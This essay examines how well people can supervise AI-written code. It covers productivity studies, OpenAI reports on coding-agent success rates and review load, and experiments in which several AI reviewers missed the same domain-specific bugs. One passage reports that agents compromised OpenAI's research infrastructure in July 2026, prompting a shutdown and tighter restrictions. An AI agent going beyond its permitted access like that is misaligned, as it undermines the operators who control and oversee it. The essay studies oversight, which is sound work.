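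An engineer who uses Claude to build their first user interface can produce more kinds of work than before, but can't necessarily check all of it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had an AI assistant, which suggests that the worry about supervision is reasonable. Some of Anthropic's engineers dealt with this by using Claude only where they fully understood what it was doing. Others delegated unfamiliar work if it was simple, easy to check or unimportant.

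The survey relied on self-reports and did not test anyone's skills. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Farrag describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Anthropic also has a more objective measure: accepted code changes per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. That supports the claim that staff produced more, but it doesn't show that they could still judge what they produced.

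The study also predates current models. The best ones available to staff then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so they could probably delegate more now. It is harder to guess whether they have become better or worse at supervising.

### AI labs in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, tracks how coding agents are changing the company's AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave its estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

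| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Staff who review that code have good reason to be suspicious, since the agents usually fail or need help. Staying watchful will be harder as the success rate rises.

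The amount of code is growing too. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated from the November report that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but doubted that productivity had risen as much. Line counts are a better measure of how much code there is to review than of productivity.

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. If careful review takes a quarter as long as writing code by hand, 24 hours' worth of code would take six hours to review. A developer could manage that occasionally, but would have little time left for anything else.

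None of these figures measures how much of the code a person read. The closest evidence comes from an earlier report from September, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, in which OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent all day watching one agent at a time would therefore see less than a third of what the agents did.

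Over the six months to July, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. But correcting an agent partway through a task is different from checking the finished code, and someone who has guided the work may too readily assume that the result is right.

OpenAI also listed decisions that people still make, including which research to prioritise, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still considered humans central to AI development. The September report does not identify who is responsible for a faulty change that an agent wrote. OpenAI may have an internal rule about this, but outsiders can more easily judge the Linux kernel's rule because the project publishes it.

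Reading code also can't catch everything agents do wrong. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. A reviewer who saw only the code an agent submitted could have missed what the agent did while working on it. The company is mainly responsible for preventing such failures because it controls what agents can access.

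Staff at both companies also seem to ask one another for help less often. OpenAI reported falling attendance at sessions where teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said junior colleagues came with questions less often. The agents may well give good answers, but a colleague who hears a question can sometimes tell that the person asking is solving the wrong problem.

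### When an AI reviews AI-written code

If people can't read all the code, another AI could review it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people and on a larger scale. It considers compulsory human review hard to defend on technical grounds, with some exceptions. At some companies, agents already review routine changes, such as updates to outside software that a program depends on. To be fair, their reviews should be compared with those of actual human reviewers, many of whom skim the code.

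Zietsman objects that an AI reviewer often has nothing to check the code against. Given only the code, it can assess whether the code is consistent and well written, but not whether it does what the developer wanted. A reviewer from the same family as the AI that wrote the code is also likely to have the same gaps in its training. A model from another family may fill some of those gaps, but it still can't check the code against a requirement that nobody wrote down.

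Zietsman tested this in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one planted bug in each, and AI tools reviewed every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude caught all of them every time. In the later experiments, the bugs were errors only under the rules of a particular industry. The table shows how many times out of five each tool caught the bugs in the third experiment.

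| Bug | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Google's Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill miscalculated | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed the same two bugs, so using both would have caught no more than using either alone. Adding Gemini would have caught the swapped fuel times, but no combination would have caught the diagnosis error. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. For the diagnosis rule, that confidence would have been misplaced with any two of these tools.

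In all five reviews, Claude missed the swapped fuel times and stated the wrong figures as the official rule. A model that makes this mistake could write the faulty function, approve it as the reviewer, and then write a test that expects a jet to carry 45 minutes of fuel. The test would pass, and the developer would see three reassuring results that came from the same mistake.

An independent test catches the error even if every model has learned the wrong fuel rule. Someone looks up the aviation rule and writes a test that requires 30 minutes of reserve fuel for a jet and 45 for a piston-engined aircraft. The computer runs the test on every version of the code, and the faulty function fails. The test also catches the error if an agent reintroduces it months later while tidying up the code.

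Tests written in advance caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, but this was almost inevitable because the tests' author knew where the bugs were. The experiments are stronger evidence that AI reviewers have blind spots than that ordinary tests would catch what those reviewers miss. A developer who has never heard of the reserve-fuel rule won't think to write a test for it. Asking an AI to write the tests may not help either. Zietsman cites a study in which AI-written tests focused on the kinds of mistakes AI makes and neglected the more varied mistakes people make.

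A written requirement can also help an AI reviewer. Zietsman had to rerun the second experiment because comments in the original code stated the correct rules, which gave Claude something to compare the code with. A team could deliberately give its AI reviewer the aviation rule along with the code. But Zietsman also cites studies in which models wrongly judged that correct code broke its written requirements.

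Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave agents 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Current agents are much better than those from early 2025, but a test still checks only what its author thought of. Zietsman would use AI review for what tests can't easily cover, such as whether the code is well structured.

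Relying on tests changes what a reviewer is responsible for. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that people should be "100% responsible" for the tests, and that if these fully captured what the product needed, nobody would have to look at the code. Few teams could guarantee that their tests were this complete. Still, someone who approves 3,000 lines of code may only have scrolled through them, while a person can realistically check twenty tests against a rulebook.

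It also changes which skills an organisation has to keep. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* described a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated ageing scientific programs and much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results. Verifying results requires someone who knows what they should look like. For the reserve-fuel function, the most useful reviewer might be a pilot who can't program but knows how much fuel a jet has to carry.
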